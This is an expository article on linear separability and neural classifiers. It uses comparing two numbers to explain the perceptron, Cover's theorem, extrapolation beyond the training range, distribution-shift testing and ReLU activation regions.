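# Linear separability in neural classifiers, and when a simple decision boundary holds far outside the training range

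## Straight boundaries, separable classes and the training range

A neural classifier sorts inputs into classes using a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights from labelled examples. With two classes, the function usually outputs a single score, whose sign gives the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero, and it can be curved or flat. A flat boundary extends indefinitely, so one fitted to examples from a small region of input space also determines how inputs outside that region are classified, correctly or not.

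Deciding whether one number, x, is greater than another, y, is about the simplest case. Suppose a network trains on the 9,900 ordered pairs of different integers from 0 to 99, and then receives the pair 10,000 and 10,001. These numbers are about a hundred times larger than any in training, and they differ by one part in ten thousand. A stored list of the training answers would not include this pair, but a straight boundary between the two classes might still classify it correctly.

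The simplest score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The points where this score is zero form a hyperplane, usually written w·x + b = 0, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the constant. A hyperplane is a point on a line, a line in the plane, and a plane in space. Each side of it is a halfspace, called a half-plane in two dimensions. Two classes are linearly separable when some hyperplane has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. The task of comparing two numbers x and y is linearly separable because x is greater than y exactly when x − y is positive. The weights are w = (1, −1), the constant is b = 0, and the boundary is the diagonal x = y. For 10,000 and 10,001 the score is −1, which is correctly negative.

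The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. A pair (x, y) lies |x − y|/√2 from the diagonal, so the nearest pairs, such as (41, 42), give a margin of about 0.71.

### Learning a line from mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 is a procedure for finding a separating hyperplane, and it is simple enough to run by hand. All weights start at zero. The procedure goes through the examples and changes the weights only when the sign of the score is wrong, counting a score of zero as wrong. It then adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1. In symbols, the update is w ← w + tx, where t is the label.

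This example uses four pairs: (6, 2), where x is greater, and (1, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 5), where it is not. The constant b stays at zero. The table lists only the steps that change the weights, for two orders of presenting the pairs.

| Order | Pair | Label | Score before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (6, 2) | +1 | 0 | (6, 2) |
| First | (1, 4) | −1 | 14 | (5, −2) |
| First | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 | (4, −4) |
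| Second | (6, 2) | +1 | 0 | (6, 2) |
| Second | (2, 5) | −1 | 22 | (4, −3) |

Both runs stop with all four pairs on the correct side. The first run's weights, (4, −4), are a multiple of (1, −1), so its boundary is exactly the diagonal. The second run's boundary is the line y = 4x/3. For 10,000 and 10,001, the second run's score is 40,000 − 30,003 = 9,997, which gives the wrong answer.

Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the procedure eventually stops, a result known as the perceptron convergence theorem. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) describes it as probably one of the first results in learning theory based on margin. Suppose some hyperplane through the origin separates the examples with margin γ, and no example lies further than R from the origin. Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, whatever the order of the examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso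 and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the proof, which bounds the length of the weight vector from below and above. Each mistake moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the true separator, so after T mistakes their length is at least Tγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to the squared length, because the perceptron updates only on inputs where the current score has the wrong sign or is zero. The length is therefore at most R√T. Both bounds can hold only if T ≤ (R/γ)².

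For the full comparison task, R² is 99² + 98² = 19,405 and γ² is one half, so the bound is 38,810 mistakes. For the four pairs above, the bound is 80, but only two or three mistakes occurred. The bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, and *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) relies on this when it applies the perceptron to very long lists of features. The bound also does not determine which separating hyperplane the procedure will reach, which matters for inputs of 10,000.

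### Labellings that no line can produce

The theorem assumes that the classes are linearly separable, which is false even for some very small problems. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label +1 when exactly one of them is 1. A separating line would need a negative score at (0, 0), so b < 0. It would also need positive scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0. But w₁ + w₂ + b is the score at (1, 1), which must be negative, so a line can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

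Minsky and Papert (1968) illustrate the difficulty with coins in *Linear Separation and Learning*. The first feature is a coin toss. The second copies the first if the object belongs to class one and reverses it if the object belongs to class two. Each feature alone carries no information about the class, but the two together determine it. A weighted sum cannot separate the classes because it only adds the features' separate contributions, and neither feature contributes anything on its own.

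A hidden layer of units between the inputs and the score removes this limit. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and the score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. A common choice of function is ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero on one side of the unit's hyperplane, z = 0, and rises linearly on the other. Two such units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), are enough for XOR if the score is the sum of their outputs minus one half.

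Subtracting the second output from the first instead gives x − y for every pair of numbers, so a ReLU network can represent the comparison task without error for numbers of any size. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that whether training finds those weights is a separate question. They cite Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 proof that deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution. That is a worst-case result, and ordinary training runs are often much easier.

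In practice, networks learn by gradient descent on a loss, a number that measures how badly the current weights fit the examples. Each step calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. For two classes the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ts)), where s is the score and t the label. A score of size 5 gives a loss of about 0.007 if it is correct and about 5 if it is wrong. With a plain weighted-sum score, each example contributes a softened perceptron update, which adds tx to the weights, scaled by a factor close to one for bad mistakes and close to zero for confident correct answers. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep moving even after the network classifies every example correctly. On separable data, this later movement turns a linear boundary towards the one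 with the largest margin.

### When many hyperplanes fit

That later movement matters because the examples themselves often leave the choice open. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^N ways of labelling N points a hyperplane through the origin can produce. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent in d dimensions, the answer does not depend on where they lie:

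C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

An offset b counts as one extra dimension, so the four corners of the XOR square have N = 4 and d = 3. Of their 16 labellings, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 are linearly separable, all except XOR and its reverse.

When the number of examples N is no larger than the number of features d, all 2^N labellings are linearly separable, including one chosen by coin tosses. A linear classifier's perfect fit to 500 examples with 1,000 features each is therefore no evidence that the labels follow a linear rule or any other rule. At N = 2d, exactly half of the labellings are separable.

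Cover also asked what such a fit implies for a new point. He called the point ambiguous if two hyperplanes both separate the training data but give it different labels, which happens exactly when some separating hyperplane can pass through it. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For random labels in high dimension, ambiguity remains nearly certain up to two training points per dimension. The probability then declines slowly and is still about one in nine at ten points per dimension. Cover explicitly left out two things that might help, the clustering of real data by class and the tendency of some training methods to place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Real data also violate general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to points on low-dimensional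 sets, and finds that the number of points a hyperplane can label freely then depends on how many dimensions the data span, not how many coordinates describe them.

The comparison task has 9,900 training pairs in two dimensions, so most new pairs are not ambiguous. Pairs near the diagonal can be, however. For example, the line y = 1.005x separates all the training pairs, but at x = 10,000 it reaches y = 10,050, so the pair (10,000, 10,001) falls on the wrong side.

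### Three ways of being outside the data

People use "outside the training data" in at least three senses. An input can lie outside the training range, which is the region of input space the examples came from. For the comparison task, this is the square from 0 to 99. An input can also lie outside the convex hull of the examples, which *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines as the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. In the plane, the hull is the polygon that a rubber band around the points would enclose. Finally, an input can be off the training distribution, meaning that the process that generated the examples would practically never produce an input of that kind.

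A point can easily be inside by one of these definitions and outside by another. If training uses only pairs that differ by at least 50, then (50, 51) is inside the range and the hull but outside the distribution. If training uses twenty pairs picked at random from the square, then (99, 0) is inside the range and the distribution but outside the hull, unless it is one of the twenty. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, formalise the second case by distinguishing a model's scope, the inputs it is meant for, from the hull of its training set, where either can contain points that the other lacks.

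The hull has had the most attention because interpolation is commonly defined as prediction inside it, and extrapolation as prediction outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that on this definition interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as the dimension d grows, unless the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion at d = 100. They also tested image data, using randomly chosen coordinates from the internal representation of a trained image network. With 10 coordinates, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1% or less for two collections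 of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Part of this follows from Cover's count. A point is outside a set's convex hull exactly when a hyperplane separates it from the set, and with few points in many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any group of the points from the rest. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used that test and found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull of its training set, though not far outside. The furthest CIFAR-10 image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced CIFAR-10 test images with the nearest points on the hull, a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%.

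Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on the coordinates. He took small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 activations of their last hidden layer through a narrow bottleneck. Eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the classification accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With sixteen numbers about half did, and in that case the distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership. Yousefzadeh had looked for such a space in a 64-dimensional layer and found none, but he had not re-described the layer in curved coordinates as Bonnasse-Gahot did, so the two findings are compatible. There is little dispute that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. Balestriero and colleagues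 conclude this themselves and want a better geometrical definition.

The dispute hardly arises for two numbers, because the hull of the 9,900 pairs fills almost the whole square, so leaving one means leaving the other. For such a task, it is more useful to define extrapolation as prediction outside the training range. Range is measured in the problem's units, so "a hundred times larger than anything in training" has a definite meaning, whereas "off the distribution" would also include changes unrelated to size, such as a switch from even numbers to odd ones. An input outside the range is not necessarily hard to classify. The pairs (10,000, 5) and (10,000, 10,001) are both far outside the square, but the two lines that the perceptron reached from its four examples both classify the first correctly and disagree only about the second.

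## How error grows with distance when the boundary is one line

Suppose a classifier's learned boundary is the line x = (1+ε)y − c instead of the diagonal x = y, and it answers "x is greater" whenever x exceeds the line's value at y. The slope error, ε, tilts the line away from the diagonal, and the offset error, c, shifts it sideways. The perceptron's second line, y = 4x/3, is the same as x = 0.75y, so ε = −0.25 and c = 0. The classifier is wrong exactly on the pairs between the learned line and the diagonal, so the shape of that region determines how its errors change with the size of the numbers.

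### A wedge and a strip

With c = 0, the two lines cross at the origin and the region between them is a wedge. For positive ε it contains the pairs with y < x < (1+ε)y. Inside the square from 0 to R, the wedge is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (R, R) and (R, R/(1+ε)), and its area is ½R × (R − R/(1+ε)). Dividing by R² gives the share of wrong answers on pairs drawn uniformly from the square:

error = ε / (2(1+ε)) ≈ ε/2

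For negative ε the share is exactly |ε|/2. In both cases R cancels, so the error rate is the same at every scale. A slope error of 0.01 misclassifies about one random pair in 200, whether the numbers go up to a hundred or a trillion. The perceptron's second line misclassifies one random pair in eight.

With ε = 0, the lines are parallel and the region is a strip of constant width. For positive c it has area cR − c²/2 inside the square, so

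error = c/R − c²/(2R²) ≈ c/R

and the error rate falls towards zero as R grows. When a line has both faults, its error rate on random pairs is at most about |ε|/2 + |c|/R. Far from the training range, only the slope matters.

For pairs a fixed distance g apart, however, accuracy falls to 50% once the numbers are large enough. When x = y + g, the right answer is "greater", but the classifier gives that answer only if g > εy − c, and εy grows in magnitude without limit as y increases. Once |ε|y exceeds g + |c|, the classifier gives the same answer to both orders of the pair. It gets (y + g, y) wrong if ε is positive and (y − g, y) wrong if ε is negative, and it gets the other order right.

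The table compares a line whose only error is 0.01 in slope with one whose only error is 0.5 in offset. "Consecutive" means pairs of neighbouring integers close to R, in both orders.

| R | Slope error 0.01, random pairs wrong | Slope error 0.01, consecutive pairs wrong | Offset error 0.5, random pairs wrong | Offset error 0.5, consecutive pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
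| 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.00005% | 0% |

With c = 0, the line can misclassify a pair only when g/y is below |ε|, so errors depend on the relative difference between the numbers. Near-diagonal pairs are those whose numbers are close relative to their size, such as 10,000 and 10,001. A line with a slope error of 0.01 correctly classifies every pair that differs by more than 1%, however large the numbers are. If a pair differs by less than 1%, the line misclassifies it in one of its two orders.

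### What a perfect fit leaves open

Perfect accuracy on the integers from 0 to 99 limits the slope error ε only loosely. For a line through the origin, the hardest training pairs are (99, 98), which requires 98ε < 1, and (98, 99), which requires 99ε > −1, so |ε| must be below about 0.01. The line with ε = 0.01 fits all 9,900 pairs. It also gets (100, 99) right, but it gives (101, 100) a score of zero and gets (102, 101) and every later pair of the form (n + 1, n) wrong. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.5% at any scale.

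With an offset, the line's slope can be further off and still fit the training pairs, because the errors in slope and offset can partly cancel inside the training range. For example, the line x = 1.02y − 1 also fits every training pair. It too first fails at (102, 101), but far outside the training range it misclassifies about 1% of random pairs, compared with 0.5% for the line without an offset.

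Whether the classifier generalises far depends on how the test pairs are chosen. The line with ε = 0.01 is 99.5% accurate on random pairs of numbers up to a trillion, but no better than chance on consecutive integers above 101. Both results hold because only about one random pair in a hundred differs by less than 1%. If the test pairs are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to a million, so that every order of magnitude is equally common, close pairs are rarer still and the same line misclassifies only about 0.07% of all test pairs.

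By the same formula, the slope error must be below roughly 1/N to classify pairs of consecutive integers correctly up to size N. Training pairs up to 99 guarantee the slope to about two decimal places, but the pair (10,000, 10,001) requires four. Any precision beyond what the training pairs guarantee has to come from the training procedure or the design of the network.

### A network tested next to the diagonal

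Faber and Wattenhofer measured this on real networks in *Neural Status Registers* (2020), using test pairs close to the diagonal. For each of the comparisons >, <, ≥, ≤, = and ≠, they trained on all 400 ordered pairs of integers from −10 to 9, labelled 1 if the comparison was true and 0 if not. The plain network had 81 parameters and one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units (a sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1). Training ran for 50,000 passes through the data, with mean absolute error as the loss.

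For each test, they drew a random number n of a given order of magnitude and compared it with every integer from n − 5 to n + 5. For = and ≠, they added more equal pairs so that both answers were equally common. They also tested their own design, the Neural Status Register (NSR), with the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over 100 training runs.

| Size of numbers | Plain network, > | NSR, > | Plain network, = | NSR, = |
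|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10² | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 10³ | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 10⁴ | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 10⁵ | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹³ | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

The plain network's results for <, ≥ and ≤ were within a few hundredths of those for >. Constant answers explain its accuracy at large sizes better than random guessing, which is how Faber and Wattenhofer describe it. Of the eleven integers, n is greater than five and not greater than the other six, which include n itself. A network that always answers "greater" therefore scores 5/11, or about 0.45, and one that never gives that answer scores 6/11, or about 0.55. If every run gave a constant answer and a little over two thirds of them gave the worse one, the average would be 0.48. The reported figure is 0.48 at all eight sizes from 10⁶ to 10¹³, whereas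 random guesses would average 0.50 and vary a little from one size to the next.

A slope error also produces constant answers. All eleven test pairs lie within 5 of the diagonal, so once the learned line is more than 5 away from the diagonal, all the pairs are on the same side of the line. Sigmoid units also flatten out at large inputs, which can have the same effect.

The plain network still did far better than its training data required. The data included the 20 pairs of equal numbers, which count as "not greater", so a separating line had to pass between those ties and the pairs where x is larger by one. Such a line could have a slope error of up to about 1/18, or 0.055. With that error, it would be about 6 units from the diagonal at 100 and would give a constant answer there. The network's measured accuracy at 100 was 1.0.

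The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of the slope error. If the learned line passes less than one unit above n, all eleven answers are right, and each further unit of drift makes about one more answer wrong. An accuracy of 0.96 at 10³ means less than half an error per eleven tests on average, so the typical drift there was about a unit or less. At 10⁴, an accuracy of 0.71 means about three errors, which suggests a drift of a few units and a slope error of a few ten-thousandths. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because it treats a network of 20 curved units as a single line and averages over runs that may differ a lot. Still, the estimated slope error is around a hundred times smaller than a perfect fit allowed. Most of that precision probably came from gradient descent, which tends to settle near the middle of the range of lines that fit.

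In the published version of *Neural Status Registers*, Faber and Wattenhofer (2023) repeated the experiment with ten random starting points and reported the mean absolute error of the network's output, where 0 is perfect. For "greater than", the plain network's error was 0.01 at 10³, 0.23 at 10⁴, 0.49 at 10⁵ and 0.52 from 10⁶ onward. The standard deviation at 10⁴ was 0.16, so some of the ten networks did much better than others at that size. They chose test pairs "right at the decision boundary" because those are the hardest. In the one-line model, a slope error of 0.0003 misclassifies only 0.015% of random pairs, so the same networks might have shown almost no error if tested on random pairs.

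### Why the subtracting unit does not drift

The NSR copies a mechanism from computer processors. To compare two numbers, a processor subtracts one from the other and records two bits, one for the sign of the result and one for whether it is zero. Each of the six comparisons is a combination of these bits. The NSR replaces the bits with smooth functions so that gradient descent can train it.

As *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) describes, the unit learns two sets of weights that select the operands from its inputs. Each set passes through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Both operands are therefore weighted averages of the inputs. With two inputs, they are px + (1−p)y and qx + (1−q)y, for some learned p and q, and their difference is

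d = px + (1−p)y − qx − (1−q)y = (p − q)(x − y)

This is a multiple of x − y for any p and q, so training cannot introduce a slope error. An ordinary hidden unit has separate weights for x and y, which training has to make equal and opposite to many decimal places. In the NSR, the softmax makes them equal and opposite automatically.

The unit then outputs the probability that the comparison is true, by applying a sigmoid to

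b + W₊ tanh(λd) + W₀(1 − 2 tanh²(λd))

where tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1. The tanh term stands in for the sign bit and the last term for the zero bit. Training sets b, W₊ and W₀, and the user chooses λ. Since x and y enter only through d, two numbers that differ by 5 at 10¹³ are the same problem as two that differ by 5 at 10. The remaining limit is arithmetic precision. Numbers stored in the common 32-bit format lose exact integers above about 16.8 million, so comparing neighbours at 10¹³ takes a 64-bit format.

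Equality was harder to learn. It is not a half-plane task, because the equal pairs form a line with unequal pairs on both sides. In training, 380 of the 400 pairs were unequal, and the plain network scored 0.95 by always answering "not equal". The NSR scored 0.93 at every size from 10² to 10¹³, and 0.92 for ≠. The constant score across sizes suggests that some runs failed to learn equality, while the others learned it for numbers of any size. If about 14 runs in 100 always answered "not equal", the average would be 0.99 in training and 0.93 outside it, which matches the table. Faber and Wattenhofer attribute the failures to unlucky initial weights. In the 2023 experiments, with balanced training sets for equality, the NSR's error was 0.00 on every comparison up to 10⁷.

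A drawback of the unit is its fixed resolution. With λ = 1, the zero bit treats any difference below 0.88 as equality. If the data contain smaller differences, the user has to know roughly how small they get and raise λ to at least the inverse of the smallest. The unit's success up to 10¹³ is also weak evidence about networks in general, because the assumption that only a difference matters is built into its design.

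Other designs in the 2023 comparison support this reading. The Neural Arithmetic Unit, a linear layer whose training pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1, had an error of 0.00 on "greater than" up to 10⁷, but between 0.33 and 0.35 on equality, which no linear score can represent. The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, an earlier and less stable design, failed on "greater than" by 10⁴, with an error of 0.50. The NSR's advantage was small when the task required no extrapolation. In judging which of two handwritten digits was larger, an image network reached 96.9% accuracy with an NSR on top and 95.2% with a plain network on top.

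### Which answers the training data settle

The two-dimensional analysis extends to any number of dimensions through the disagreement region. In its simplest form, this region is the set of Cover's ambiguous points, which hyperplanes that separate the training data can classify differently. These hyperplanes all agree outside the region, so if the true boundary is a hyperplane, their classification there is correct at any distance from the training data.

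In the comparison task with integers from 0 to 99, a line that separates the training data can tilt by about 2% in either direction. At y = 10,000, the most tilted lines pass through x = 9,799 and x = 10,205. The training data therefore determine the answer for every pair of that size whose numbers differ by more than about 200, but for none whose numbers are much closer. Far from the training range, the undetermined region contains about 2% of random pairs. It also contains every pair in a test like Faber and Wattenhofer's, where the numbers differ by at most 5, once the numbers reach a few hundred.

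Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use a version that tolerates small errors. For a classifier f and a tolerance β, a point belongs to the region if two classifiers of the same type disagree on it and each differs from f on at most a fraction β of the training distribution. With more training examples, the learner can use a smaller β, which shrinks the region.

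### Accepting or rejecting a test set

Earlier theory bounded the error on new data using a distance between the training and test distributions. The usual distance is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in how often any two classifiers of a given type disagree. Known algorithms for computing it take exponential time even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues changed the task to let the learner reject the test set. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the test distribution, and outputs a classifier only if it accepts the test set.

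Testable learning with distribution shift assumes nothing about the test distribution. The learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, its classifier has error at most α on the test distribution. Completeness means that the learner accepts if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

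The disagreement region gives a direct way to meet both conditions. The learner trains until fresh training examples rarely fall into the region, then accepts the test set only if a small share of its unlabelled points do. In the comparison task, this procedure accepts random pairs of numbers near 10,000 if an error of a few per cent is acceptable, but rejects pairs of consecutive integers of that size. It would reject them even if the classifier had learned the exact diagonal, which classifies them perfectly, because nearby lines fit the training data equally well.

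Halfspaces through the origin are the easy case because the sign of w·x depends only on the direction of x. Any such halfspace gives (10,000, 10,001) the same label as (1, 1.0001), which is within the training range but very close to the boundary. If the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the share of inputs on which two such halfspaces disagree is proportional to the angle between their weight vectors, so low training error guarantees a small angle. The learner must still check that the test points do not cluster near the learned boundary, which takes time polynomial in the number of dimensions d and in 1/α. Klivans and colleagues proved this for all isotropic log-concave training distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions with equal variance in every direction, and allowed some wrong labels.

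A general halfspace can also have an offset, and then the disagreement method can fail badly. Suppose the true boundary lies at distance √d from the origin, in an unknown direction. The projection of a standard Gaussian input onto any one direction exceeds √d in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−d/2), which for 100 dimensions is about 4 in 10²². Practically every training example is then on the same side of the true boundary, and boundaries at that distance fit equally well in every direction. But a typical Gaussian input in d dimensions is itself about √d from the origin, so around half of all inputs are far enough out that they could lie beyond one of these boundaries. These inputs are all in the disagreement region, so the learner would have to reject them even if the test data had no shift, unless the number of training examples were exponential in d.

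In the plane, an offset error becomes harmless with distance, but an error in direction still matters far away. The offset causes trouble here indirectly, by moving the boundary out of the training data, which leaves the learner with no information about the boundary's direction.

Klivans and colleagues avoid the problem by treating two cases separately. If a sample of about d^(O(log 1/α)) training examples contains both labels, they show that the learner can estimate the halfspace precisely enough for the disagreement method. If only one label appears, the learner predicts that label everywhere. It then checks whether the test data's means, variances and higher moments, up to degree about log(1/α), match those of a Gaussian. If they match, few test points lie far out in any direction, so few can be beyond the hidden boundary. The running time is d^(O(log 1/α)), which is more than polynomial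 but far less than exponential.

Their follow-up, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), indicates that this added difficulty is hard to avoid. It proves that no statistical query algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for a single general halfspace, unless each class makes up at least a fraction α of the training data. Statistical query algorithms use the data only through approximate averages and include most forms of gradient descent.

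### Later results on halfspaces

The completeness condition is weak for extrapolation because it only requires a learner to accept data that has not shifted. A learner that rejected every set of larger numbers would satisfy it. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore designed learners that must also accept a wide range of shifted distributions, including some with several peaks or heavy tails. For regions bounded by several hyperplanes, their test checks whether too much of the test data lies close to the learned boundary. Having too many near-diagonal pairs is a special case of this.

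Real labels rarely follow a halfspace exactly. The standard measure of this mismatch is λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single halfspace achieves. Klivans and colleagues showed that an error proportional to λ is unavoidable. The usual guarantee adds the best training error to λ, so when the two distributions are identical, it allows up to three times the best possible error. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the extra term by requiring that, for every halfspace f, the classifier's disagreement with f on the test inputs be at most f's training error plus α. The learner can check this condition without test labels, and meeting it guarantees a test error of at most λ + α. For Gaussian training data in d dimensions, Stavropoulos proved that statistical query algorithms need about d^(Ω(1/α)) time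 to meet this stricter standard, and the known algorithms take about d^(1/α²).

Rejecting a whole test set is also wasteful if only a few points are doubtful. In an older model called PQ learning, the learner outputs a classifier and a selector, which decides point by point whether to answer. Together they must rarely give a wrong answer on test data, and they may refuse to answer on only a small share of the training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, build the selector by repeated filtering. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average over the test points with a given predicted label is much larger than over the corresponding training points. It discards the points where that polynomial is largest, then searches again. Each round removes far more test data than training data. The method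 gives the best known error bounds for linear separators with Gaussian training data, and it runs in polynomial time for functions of a fixed number of halfspaces at constant error.

These algorithms all rely on a well-behaved training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without such an assumption, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting single points. A learner that rejects a test set has detected some difference between training and test data, and such a weak detector can be boosted into one that sorts individual points. PQ learning of halfspaces was already believed to be intractable in general, so the same now holds for accept-or-reject learning, even when the classes have a margin. The hardness disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner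 can request labels for points of its choice.

Part of that last proof applies to comparing numbers. Let w be the true weight vector and ŵ an estimate of it, both of length 1, and suppose they are at most γ/3 apart. For any input x of length 1, the scores w·x and ŵ·x differ by at most γ/3. If ŵ·x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value, it has the same sign as w·x. A selector that answers only in that case makes no mistakes, and it answers every input whose true score is at least γ in absolute value.

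The comparison task first requires scaling each pair to length 1. The pair (10,000, 5) then has a true score of about 0.71, and the rule guarantees an answer even if ŵ is off by 0.23. The pair (10,000, 10,001) has a score of −0.00005, so ŵ must be within about 0.000017 of the truth for the same guarantee. If we know only that the line passes through the origin and that its slope is off by at most 0.01, then ŵ is within about 0.005 of the truth. The selector would then answer every pair whose numbers differ by more than about 3%, however large they are, but not (10,000, 10,001).

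## How hidden units divide the input space, and what is left far from the data

The slope estimates for Faber and Wattenhofer's plain networks treated each network as a single line, but a network with hidden units can have a boundary made of many pieces. With ReLU units, every piece is straight, and the units' hyperplanes determine where the pieces meet and which ones continue beyond the training range.

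### One line per unit

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), where b is its bias. With two inputs, the line w·x + b = 0 separates the points where the unit is on from those where it is off. The lines of a hidden layer cut the plane into activation regions, and the same units are on throughout each region.

Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The kth line then crosses the k − 1 earlier lines at k − 1 different points. These points divide it into k pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. The plane starts as one region, so n lines produce

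1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions.

We can count the unbounded regions by drawing a circle that encloses all the crossing points. Each line meets the circle twice, so n lines divide it into 2n arcs, and each arc lies in a different unbounded region. Twelve units therefore give 24 unbounded regions out of 79. With d inputs instead of two, the maximum number of regions is the sum of (n choose j) for j from 0 to d. Thomas Zaslavsky proved this in 1975, and Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues applied it to ReLU layers in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

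The score of a network with one hidden layer is a₀ + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where aᵢ is the weight on unit i's output. Inside a region, each unit that is on contributes aᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and the others contribute nothing, so the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Crossing unit i's line adds or removes that unit's term, which is zero on the line, so the score changes slope there but does not jump.

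The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is therefore straight inside each region and can bend only where it crosses a unit's line. These lines have no ends, which limits what one hidden layer can do. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* that the points where the output of a one-hidden-layer network changes slope always form complete lines. The function max(0, x, y) changes slope along three half-lines that meet at the origin, so no network with one hidden layer can compute it exactly. A unit that bends the boundary inside the training range also affects the score along the rest of its line, at any distance.

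### A triangle and a diagonal

Three units are enough to enclose part of the plane. Let

h₁ = max(0, −x), h₂ = max(0, −y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 10)

and let the score be 1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃. All three units are off in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), where the score is 1. The three lines cut the rest of the plane into six regions, and the boundary has one straight piece in each.

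| Units on | Boundary piece | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x = −1 | (−1, 11) | (−1, 0) |
| h₁, h₂ | x + y = −1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| h₂ | y = −1 | (0, −1) | (11, −1) |
| h₂, h₃ | x = 11 | (11, −1) | (11, 0) |
| h₃ | x + y = 11 | (11, 0) | (0, 11) |
| h₁, h₃ | y = 11 | (0, 11) | (−1, 11) |

The result is a slightly enlarged triangle with its corners cut off. Replacing the constant 1 with 0.1 brings the boundary closer to the original triangle and makes the cuts ten times shorter.

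Two units could not have done this. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) give a new proof that if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs, each class region is either empty or unbounded, whatever the depth. They also show that, for almost all settings of the weights, a single hidden layer with one more unit than the number of inputs can enclose at most one separate region of each class, which for two inputs and three hidden units means at most one triangle.

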